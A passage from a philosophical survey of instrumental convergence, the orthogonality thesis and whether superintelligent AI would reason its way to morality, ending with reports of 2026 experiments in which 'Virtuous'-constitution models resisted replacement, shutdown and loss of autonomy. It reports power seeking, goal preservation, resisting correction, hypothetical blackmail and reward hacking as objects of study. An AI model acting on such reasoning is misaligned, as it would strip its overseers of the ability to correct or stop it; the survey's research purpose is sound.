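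Bostrom thinks that, for software agents, keeping a goal is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. A carrier that could copy itself exactly might let someone delete the original, because the copy would still deliver the parcel. He also lists cases in which an agent would change its own final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal. It might change its goals because other people care what they are, or because it wants to be the sort of agent that acts from compassion. It might also delete part of its goals because storing that part would use more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

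Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but they have little in common with the drives in Katsafanas's theory. *Instrumental succession* explains that Omohundro meant a disposition rather than a psychological mechanism. Bostrom avoids the word because we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

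Like constitutivism, this argument begins with the idea of an agent and ends with goals that nearly all agents share. But Bostrom is predicting what agents will do, not claiming that they ought to do it. He expects them to want survival as a means to their other goals, so the parcel carrier would stop caring about survival after the delivery. He also allows exceptions. An agent whose only goal was to destroy itself would have no use for a long life, but it would still be an agent. A constitutive aim can't have exceptions, because anything that lacked it wouldn't be acting.

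A constitutivist could add the instrumental principle, which would give the carrier's wish to survive some authority, but no more than the goal of making the delivery has. Caligula has a reason to stay alive because he can then torture more people, which is the same kind of reason a doctor has to stay alive to treat more patients.

### One outcome or three

A small example shows what it means for something to be useful for most goals. Suppose an agent can either Commit, which leads to outcome A, or Wait, which lets it choose later among B, C and D. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Commit is better only if A is the best outcome, so Wait is better in three cases out of four.

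The shape of the distribution makes no difference as long as it is the same for all four outcomes. But suppose we know that agents of this kind tend to care more about A, perhaps because their developers trained them to bring it about. If we draw A's value evenly from between 0 and 2, and the other values evenly from between 0 and 1, then half the time A is worth more than 1 and is the best outcome. In the other half, A is best in one case out of four. Commit is therefore better in 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 of cases, and Wait in only 3/8. Or suppose that B, C and D differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, so that they always share one value. If we draw this value and A's from the same distribution, Wait is better only half the time.

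Waiting may also reduce the value the agent gets. If it subtracts 0.25, and all four values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, Wait is better in only about half of cases.

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, as Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both point out. The first is that power or resources would help an agent achieve most goals, and the second is that the agent will probably pursue them. The second can be false even if the first is true, because pursuing something useful can have drawbacks. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so this reply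 assumes something about its desires. His answer is fair if the drawback is boredom. But a more capable agent would also fail less often and waste less of whatever it was trying to obtain, which most agents would have some reason to care about.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and asks whether existing accounts can support the argument. On one account, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. The Commit and Wait example does not need such an account because it compares only how much the agent values each outcome.

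### What random desires would favour

Gallow investigates the second claim by supposing that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This result has little bearing on Bostrom's thesis, because agents would survive or gather resources to be in a better position for later choices. Gallow's results about sequences of choices are more relevant.

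In one of his examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. It will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be the best. With four prizes, this is the same as choosing between Commit and Wait. So agents with random desires do tend to favour choices that allow more choices later.

Gallow argues that this isn't a tendency to stay alive. Suppose the agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that can stick to a plan, and whose desires we sample at random, is much more likely to play in the first round than to choose safety, because most available plans begin with playing. The example is a good warning against equating survival with keeping one's options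 open. But it works only because the safe option ends the agent's choices, whereas staying alive usually preserves them.

Gallow does find support for goal preservation. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes A and B, and changing its desires now would make it choose A. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever prize it prefers. It may also care whether its desires change, so A with new desires is a different outcome from A with the old ones. The agent is then comparing A with new desires to the better of A and B with its old desires. If we draw the values of these three outcomes as we did for Commit and Wait, it keeps its desires in two cases out of three.

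Finally, he finds that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, agents tend to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible results. Averages tend to be less extreme, so a gamble is less likely to be the best or worst of three or more options. This tendency might count against self-improvement, since an agent may not know what it will choose once it is cleverer.

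Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. An agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. Someone who has to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. This reasoning holds for choices with very many options, but even a modest tendency could matter a great deal when the choice is between allowing a shutdown and preventing it.

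### When power can be ranked

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known formal results on power in 2021. They showed that in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most goals an agent could have. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that such theorems assume a lot about the agent's goals and surroundings. Turner's theorems, for example, assume that the agent moves forever through a finite set of states and maximises a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less.

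Tarsney wants a more general result. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and it maximises the expected value of the final outcome. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing them at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of values, and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent to everything. He then compares four criteria for when one position gives more power than another.

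| A position gives more power than another if it offers | An agent with unknown goals will choose it |
|---|---|
| all of the other's lotteries and at least one more | more than half the time |
| all of the other's lotteries and every slight variation on them | with probability 1 |
| all of the other's lotteries and at least one more, after we relabel the outcomes | at least half the time |
| all of the other's lotteries and every slight variation on them, after we relabel the outcomes | more than half the time |

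Relabelling the outcomes makes it possible to compare Commit with Wait. Wait doesn't offer outcome A, but if the labels A and B were swapped, Wait would offer everything that Commit now offers and more.

Survival roughly fits the first row. An agent that is destroyed has only one lottery left, whatever will happen without it. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources fit less well, because the claim that money or energy helps with every possible goal is an idealisation. In the second row, where power increases in every direction, Tarsney shows that any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain that power.

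Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these definitions often don't rank them. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair of positions and still predict which one agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, it goes as follows:

1. An agent can choose Remove or Boost. Remove lets it rule out one outcome, and each of the others then has probability 1/3. Boost lets it raise one outcome to probability 1/2, and each of the others then has probability 1/6.
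2. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It expects 1 from Remove and 5/6 from Boost, so it chooses Remove.
3. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It expects 1/3 from Remove and 1/2 from Boost, so it chooses Boost.
4. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we don't know which kind it is more likely to be, so we can't say which option it is more likely to choose.

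An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it might gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other position could be better for it, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. So the thesis predicts more about a system with a real chance of taking over the world than about one with many strong rivals. For a system with such rivals, seeking power would be dangerous and would rule out a quiet life.

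An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one could gain power only at the others' expense. Conflict between people and AI systems would presumably be more like the second case.

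All these results assume that the agent's goals are random or unknown, but developers know something about the systems they train. Tarsney accepts that AI agents might have values that make them reluctant to seek power. An experimenter could test this by assigning the same system many different goals, giving it the same opportunity to avoid shutdown each time, and counting how often it did so. If it avoided shutdown just as often when shutdown wouldn't affect its task, it probably wouldn't value survival merely as a means to that task.

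### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that means-end rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent is means-end irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so abandoning it isn't a failure of this kind.

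This fits the wide form of the instrumental principle, which an agent can satisfy by giving up the end. Showing that the agent should have kept its goal would require reasons for having that goal. Southan and colleagues call this a matter of ends-rationality and point out that Bostrom's argument concerns only means.

Their argument is persuasive when an agent drops a goal immediately, but less so when the change comes later. Suppose that on Monday the parcel carrier can press a button that will replace its goal on Tuesday, and it knows the parcel won't arrive on Friday unless it keeps its present goal. If it presses the button while still intending to deliver the parcel, it seems to fail by its own standards on Monday, whatever it wants on Tuesday.

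Bostrom's prediction may also hold even if rationality permits agents to drop their goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that the dispute is only about words, because the systems to worry about are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Such a system would judge a change of goal by whether it led to more of what it wants now, and would usually reject the change, whether or not rationality required it to. The timing problem is therefore a bigger problem for a constitutivist who hopes to derive a norm of sticking to one's goals than for someone who only wants to know what an AI system will do.

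### Values that survive competition

Selection could give agents similar values even if they never worked out that those values were useful. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains how this happened in living things. An organism has to keep taking in resources and repairing itself, or it dies. Natural selection eliminated organisms that did this badly, and the survivors inherited mechanisms that reject dangerous actions in advance. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without having to infer that it might be poisonous, and without needing some further goal that survival would serve.

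This comes closer than Bostrom's argument to giving agents a shared final goal. But it explains only why a value is common, not why anyone ought to have it. It also applies only to agents with a history of competition, and a designer could build a single agent that had never competed with anything.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong post that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, applies the idea to AI. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, the winners will tend to be those that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world better. The author doesn't expect intelligent systems to become kind, and accepts that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips is possible. But the post argues that such a system would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every revolution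 in its understanding of physics and resist changes to its goals that would make it more competitive.

But a paperclip maximiser could pursue intelligence as a means and put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. As long as it behaved just like a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake, selection couldn't favour either one. The author replies that keeping the goal would still put the agent at a disadvantage. That is probably true, but the disadvantage might be tiny if the agent could store a description of a paperclip and ignore it for a million years.

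A system with a trivial goal might also win so early that it had no rivals left. The author regards this as the most serious difficulty, and answers that staying in control of everything would be hard and would keep requiring more intelligence. But an agent can use a great deal of intelligence to guard a paperclip factory without coming to value intelligence for its own sake.

Competition may not favour intelligence, either. A commenter on the post points to ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings so well, and suggests that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves easily might outcompete a few clever ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but bacteria have adapted well to our antibiotics.

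Humans are mixed evidence on whether goals become more general as intelligence grows. The author argues that they do, because people build particle colliders, which is far from anything evolution selected their ancestors to do. But people also use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that selection favoured, so we can't assume that AI systems will go on valuing whatever helped their predecessors to win. The author says the argument would be wrong if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments, which researchers could test on a small scale.

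Heylighen doesn't think selection has given today's AI systems a desire to survive. Developers and users select language models for being useful, not for sustaining themselves, so he expects the models to be submissive and even sycophantic. He also rejects Bostrom's argument, because an agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and no computer could examine all the combinations. Any workable intelligence therefore needs a sense of what is relevant. Language models get theirs from human writing, which he thinks also teaches them human values.

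Heylighen is right that selection for usefulness differs from selection for survival. But an agent can see that some means are useful without listing every possible obstacle, just as a person can see that she will need money without knowing everything she will spend it on. Heylighen imagines an AI system that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs through training. Even if they can, the example shows how a system with no interests of its own could adopt a harmful goal in order to achieve its user's goal. Selection for usefulness might sometimes make this worse, because users will often prefer an agent that keeps working on a task despite interruptions, and such an agent may be harder to stop.

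## Whether a superintelligence would reason its way to morality

Most agents have reason to survive and gather resources only as a means to something else. A very intelligent system might also come to want the right things for their own sake, because it would think harder than we do about what is worth wanting. If a constitutivist derivation of morality were sound, such a system could presumably understand it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason to doubt that understanding it would change what the system did.

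### A planner without full rationality

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

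Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Derek Parfit imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who cares about pain in the ordinary way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and act on, a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever else full rationality requires.

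The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Even if a belief about what is good can move an agent by itself, a system might have a stronger desire that overrides the belief, or it might never form the belief, however intelligent it became. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

A constitutivist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. Korsgaard could say that the sand-counter isn't a true agent, because it never asks whether its desire to count sand is a reason to count it. But this doesn't make it less capable, since it can still raise money to travel to the beach and get past anyone who tries to stop it.

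Enoch invented the shmagent to question the authority of agency, but an AI system like the sand-counter would be a real one. On Silverstein's view, only beings that can act for reasons have reasons, so if the sand-counter isn't an agent, it makes no mistake when it kills people, any more than a landslide does. On a thinner conception of agency, such as Smith's or Gewirth's, it probably is an agent and has reason to spare people, but it can ignore that reason, as Caligula does. Neither view gives constitutivists grounds to expect it to behave well.

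In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes five features that would make an AI system a genuine agent: a drive to preserve itself, the ability to start acting unprompted, psychological continuity over time, responsiveness to reasons, and a stable character. She thinks that current language models already have the first to some degree and arguably some of the fourth. Her standard for responsiveness is weak, since it requires only that in at least one possible situation the system would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. An amoral planner could apparently meet all five conditions, so a system that clearly met these criteria for agency might still not care about morality.

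Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument, however good, would move every possible mind. He reasons that a mind is a physical system, and if one system changes its behaviour on hearing an argument, there could be another that hears the same argument and does something else. His claim covers any constitutivist derivation.

This seems true, but it applies to logic as much as to ethics. A mind could accept that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale, and then conclude nothing. We don't usually count this against logic, and such a mind would be hopeless at planning. To predict what AI systems will do, we need to know whether a mind that plans well could still be unmoved by ethics. Several philosophers doubt that it could.

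### Questioning everything but the goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control is plausible for general intelligence, meaning a greater degree of the kind people have. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the premises concern different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

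Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about superintelligence expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everybody would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Yet to think of the off switch, it has to step back from the board and consider its wider situation. People who can do that can also ask whether to keep playing, and an adult may decide to let a child win. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why the program would reflect on its wider situation but not on its goal.

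In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that it would often change it. He gives the usual argument for goal preservation. A paperclip maximiser that considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal would have to judge by the number of paperclips, so it would normally keep its goal. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it unless it adopted ecosystem preservation, it might give in, but only for the sake of the paperclips.

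Häggström also thinks Müller and Cannon confuse being able to consider a thought with being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't conclude that it is. AlphaGo+++ can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", the answer may be no. If it means "bad for the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program can conclude that it would be and still not care.

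This is convincing for a system that judges everything by one definite goal, but whether a general intelligence would be like that is part of the dispute. A biologist asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. He replied that if it switched for that reason, maximising paperclips had never been its real goal. He now admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that minds can have fixed final goals. He also suggests that people revise their goals because they are confused about what they want. That may be true of someone who drifts into a cult, but it poorly describes someone who gives up a racist ideal after thinking hard about it.

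Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers two explanations of why an AI system might not revise its goals even though people revise theirs. One is that our truly final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. The other is that an AI system's goals come from a source separate from its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, programmers choose a reward function, and the system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. They can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. Some systems have found a flaw in a video game's scoring and moved in circles indefinitely, skilfully collecting points while ignoring the game's intended goal.

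The game example shows that great skill can serve a silly goal, but the skill is narrow. Dung leaves open whether every reward function could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests a reason some might not. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what is ethically relevant may depend on each other, so a system couldn't easily lose one without damaging the other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an amoral superintelligence would still be possible, but people would be unlikely to build one by default. This is the most promising argument for convergence because researchers can test its claim about how minds develop.

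### From an unclear goal to everyone's goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that few interesting goals are as clear as the one Häggström gives his paperclip maximiser. The goal of making paperclips, for example, leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. If something counts only when it has a realistic chance of holding paper together, the maximiser would need to leave some paper and some people to use it.

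Nobody could program all these answers in advance, so the system would have to learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of success, and if that standard is a further goal, the further goal was the real one all along. Petersen's way out is to say that coherence can guide the system without being a goal itself. His argument then runs:

1. A system with a complex goal works out the details by making its beliefs and its possible goals cohere.
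2. Coherence extends over time, so the system should cooperate with its later selves.
3. Software can split and make copies of itself, so there is no sharp line between a later self and a separate successor that inherits the goal.
4. The system should therefore also look backwards and respect the goals of those who aimed it at its own goal, including its human designers.
5. The designers got their goals from others in the same way, so there is no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's.
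6. Seeking coherence among everyone's goals is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen illustrates the second step with Hortense, whom Street invented as a more realistic version of Parfit's man. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She therefore seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

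Petersen's first step is a good answer to Häggström, because a system that is still working out its goal can change what it pursues without judging the change by a fixed standard. The fourth step is much weaker. The maximiser has reason to cooperate with its successors because they will make paperclips. Its designers' intentions are useful evidence of what "paperclip" means, but it doesn't follow that the maximiser should care about anything else the designers want. Similarly, a woman finishing her grandfather's novel may read his letters to learn how he meant it to end without having to adopt his politics.

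The fifth step also moves too quickly from the claim that a boundary is blurred to the claim that there is no difference. Red shades gradually into orange, but tomatoes and carrots are still different colors. And Caligula could know exactly which ancestors and tutors gave him his tastes without caring about their happiness.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thinks Bostrom is already committed to the first three steps of the argument. If we treat those as certain, each of the last three needs a probability of about 67% to give that result, which seems generous for the fourth. He also exempts systems with goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making objects from a certain alloy in a certain shape and size, so his argument gives no protection against them.

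### Would a better reasoner see what matters?

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinions, have a more direct argument. A system that could outwit humanity would have to know a lot of mathematics, which it couldn't learn by observation alone. If it can reason its way to mathematical truths, we should expect it to find moral truths too, such as that suffering is bad and that it would be wrong to turn the universe into paperclips. A superintelligence that missed these truths is conceivable but would be surprising, like a person who is brilliant at everything else but denies evolution.

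The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. Someone who makes a mistake in arithmetic will contradict herself if she keeps going, and a better reasoner would notice, but Caligula need never contradict himself. If reasoning mainly makes our views more coherent, it could lead different minds to different coherent sets of values. A realist has to add that good reasoners can recognise some values as correct. Many people feel they do this when they think about pain, but that feeling may come from the values they started with.

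Häggström points out that even if there are moral facts, a superintelligence would have to be able to learn them and then act on what it learned. He calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The last condition relies on internalism about moral judgment, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. This differs from the internalism about reasons that Williams defended. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If these views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

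Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't help. Consider an amoralist, who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but doesn't care about any of it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist, but they say that an amoralist doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, because she uses the word "wrong" without the motive that a real moral judgment involves. They can say the same about a system that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. A constitutivist who says that the sand-counter isn't a real agent is in the same position, because neither description helps us stop the system.

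A realist could reply that the system has missed a fact and is to that extent a worse reasoner. But it is hard to see how this would hinder its plans. It could predict what moral people would say and do just as accurately, and that is all it needs to know about morality to carry them out.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and try to find out, rather than pursue a fixed objective. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, reply that people sometimes want bad or pointless things. They want engineers to aim for machines that respond to good reasons for adopting ends, and they think a machine that doesn't do this isn't really intelligent, however efficient it is. They don't go as far as asking for autonomy in Kant's sense, which machines may never be capable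 of.

Refusing to call an efficient machine intelligent wouldn't make it less dangerous. But the proposal is sensible advice to designers, and it fits the orthogonality thesis well, since nobody would need to design for good ends if intelligence brought them with it. The hard part is deciding which ends the machine should count as good, because the people who train it disagree.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to avoid metaethics. He cites Kornai's hope of binding AI to Gewirth's principle as one reason the orthogonality thesis needs a defence. His version of the thesis is narrower than Bostrom's, claiming only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unworkably complex to describe and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

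Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must hold that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue G. It would follow that a human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years would fail to design one. It would also follow that no pattern of rewards could train such a system and no evolutionary pressure could produce it. These are extraordinary claims, especially since people could want to build the algorithm without sharing its goal, for example because someone had threatened them.

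Armstrong's argument is very strong against the view that a superintelligence must be moral, but much weaker against Railton or Petersen, who mainly discuss what is likely. A society could build an amoral superintelligence given a million years, but we can't infer from this how often companies would build one by accident. Armstrong says the thesis is mainly useful to AI designers as a warning not to rely on high intelligence to produce good goals.

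### Convergence may not favour us

In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), Tim Mulgan contrasts two forecasts. The Humean forecast is that superintelligences could have any desires, however much they learned. The Kantian forecast is that knowledge would change their desires, and rational beings would end up wanting the same things. Mulgan thinks the Kantian forecast could be right even for programs that people designed for purposes as different as fighting wars and comforting the lonely, though he admits that this seems ridiculous. Every agent has some use for knowledge, and in trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changed what they wanted.

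He warns that this wouldn't necessarily be good for us. To be reliably kind to people, a system must understand from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and relationships that can go badly. It would then be a rational agent. If the Kantian forecast is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents, perhaps on some purpose in which humans don't matter. So trying to build a friendly superintelligence could make us worse off than leaving it to its own desires.

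A commenter on the article objects that Kant's moral law is formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. Superintelligences that converged on Korsgaard's version of the moral law could therefore still want different things, and they would have to respect our humanity. Mulgan's warning is much more worrying for someone who expects superintelligences to discover a cosmic purpose instead.

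Häggström describes how moral convergence could go badly. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true and superintelligences had to act on it, they might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and converting almost everything else. But a superintelligence compelled by the moral truth might not accept that compromise.

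Some possibilities lie between complete orthogonality and a single shared morality. Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing a system's goals as a point that moves as the system reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most points could be resting places, whereas if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, there is only one. There might instead be a few, each attracting the goals that start near it, in which case the goals developers initially give the system would largely determine where it ended up.

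Starting values also matter because a moral system would have the same reason as a paperclip maximiser to keep its goals. Sekatskaya asks why a superintelligence that could rewrite itself wouldn't delete its concern for people if that concern stood in its way. She compares deleting it to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies, which we would refuse even for a reward. Reflection might therefore protect the good values a system already had, even if it couldn't create them.

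Sekatskaya adds that the system must identify with its values, and she doubts it would identify with values that people imposed under threat of retraining or deletion. She also points out that if moral truths exist and the system found that our instructions conflicted with them, it would be morally obliged to disobey us.

### What trained models show

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models had more similar preferences. We would expect this result if intelligence led minds to the same values, but also if the models had learned from the same sources. Developers train large models on much of the same human writing, and then train most of them to be similar kinds of assistant. More capable models would learn this shared material better and so agree more, including where the material is wrong.

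Researchers could separate these explanations by training increasingly capable models on writing with very different moral outlooks. If the models' preferences still grew more alike, that would be evidence that reasoning leads to shared values. Until someone does this, shared training data seems the simpler explanation.

Two experiments from 2026 varied the values directly. Both used constitutional training, in which one model criticises and rewrites answers using a written list of principles, or constitution, and researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, only to be helpful. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful requests in their tests. They then trained copies of it on four constitutions: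 a consequentialist one, a deontological one based on Kant, one based on Aristotle's account of the virtues, and one for a subordinate assistant that leaves all ultimate ends to people.

The researchers trained each copy on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests. For some copies, the harmful requests all came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers then tested every copy on many kinds of harmful request and on 360 statements that a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist or a deferential assistant might accept or reject.

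Even the copies that had seen only one category became much safer in general. The least safe of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. So the four constitutions led to broadly similar conduct, but the copies didn't come to share an ethical theory. The consequentialist copies agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, while the deontological copies did the opposite. The results for the subordinate copies were less clear, partly because one of them hedged so much.

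The copies had learned to refuse many of the same requests, such as how to rob a shop, but for different reasons, and they applied those reasons to questions outside their training. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest this happens because a model learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and later training brings out one of them. Other researchers had already found that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. If a little training can turn similar models towards good or bad conduct, their abilities don't determine their values, at least at this level.

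These results also give Railton some support, since the models seem to learn values in bundles rather than one at a time. But the bundles can be bad as well as good, and a model as small as Mistral-7B can't do much of the reflection that Müller and Cannon have in mind.

The second experiment used an ideal of agency much closer to the constitutivists' own. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) wrote a "Virtuous" constitution for an AI that "prioritizes its own rational virtue" and helps people as a way of exercising it. This AI judges every instruction and resists being shaped by rewards or approval. It shouldn't accept a humiliating shutdown, though it may accept a reasoned termination. The researchers compared this constitution with a "Subordinate" one and a generic "helpful and harmless" one.

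Researchers first measured how often small models agreed with 779 statements expressing traits that would be dangerous in a far more capable system, such as a desire for power or for freedom from monitoring. They then tested how larger models behaved. In 50 scenarios, a user who plausibly had the authority to do so pressed the model to give up something, such as computing power or the right to act without approval. In another 240, the model read in an inbox about a decision by its organisation, such as a plan to replace the model, and the researchers recorded whether it acted against that decision.

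At every level of training, the Virtuous models agreed with more dangerous statements than any other models, and the Subordinate models agreed with the fewest. Further training an already safe model on Virtuous examples made it agree with more of them. The larger Virtuous models also resisted people's decisions more than the Subordinate ones did. But for ordinary harmful requests, such as help with weapons or misinformation, the safety ranking was reversed, because the Subordinate models were more willing to do what bad people asked.

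The paper's title overstates these results. A model that learns to judge instructions for itself will naturally be less supportive of oversight, so the scores partly reflect what the researchers wrote in the constitution. In the inbox scenarios, acting against a decision could mean anything from asking the organisation to reconsider, which isn't dangerous, to blackmailing someone. The researchers also trained the models to have these values, so none of the models discovered them by reasoning.

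Still, the experiment suggests a problem with hoping that a superintelligence would become an ideal rational agent. Korsgaard might be pleased with a system that governs itself and refuses to take part in crimes. But the people who built it might want to correct it or switch it off, and it could ask them to justify this first. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that a virtuous superintelligence might decide to let humanity flourish, perhaps within limits it thought suited our abilities, so the decision would not be entirely ours.

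## Whether norms of agency can carry the detail of human values

A superintelligence could accept every norm that follows from agency and still have no interest in music, jokes or children. How much that matters depends on how much of human value those norms contain and how bad it would be to lose the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences) argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality will contain "almost nothing of worth".

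### Many values and no common core

Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, separates three claims:

- Value is intrinsically complex. It consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
- Value is incompressible. Attempts to reduce it to a short principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, fail.
- Value is fragile. If an exact description of a worthwhile life took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it.

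To support the claim that human values are complex, Yudkowsky cites William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues against shortening the list by saying that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would ignore freedom and produce happiness more efficiently, by making a huge number of brains and setting each one to maximum happiness. If that seems worse than a free and fairly happy society, then we don't value freedom only for the happiness it brings. A committed hedonist could reply that our reaction is a mistake, but few people are hedonists of that kind.

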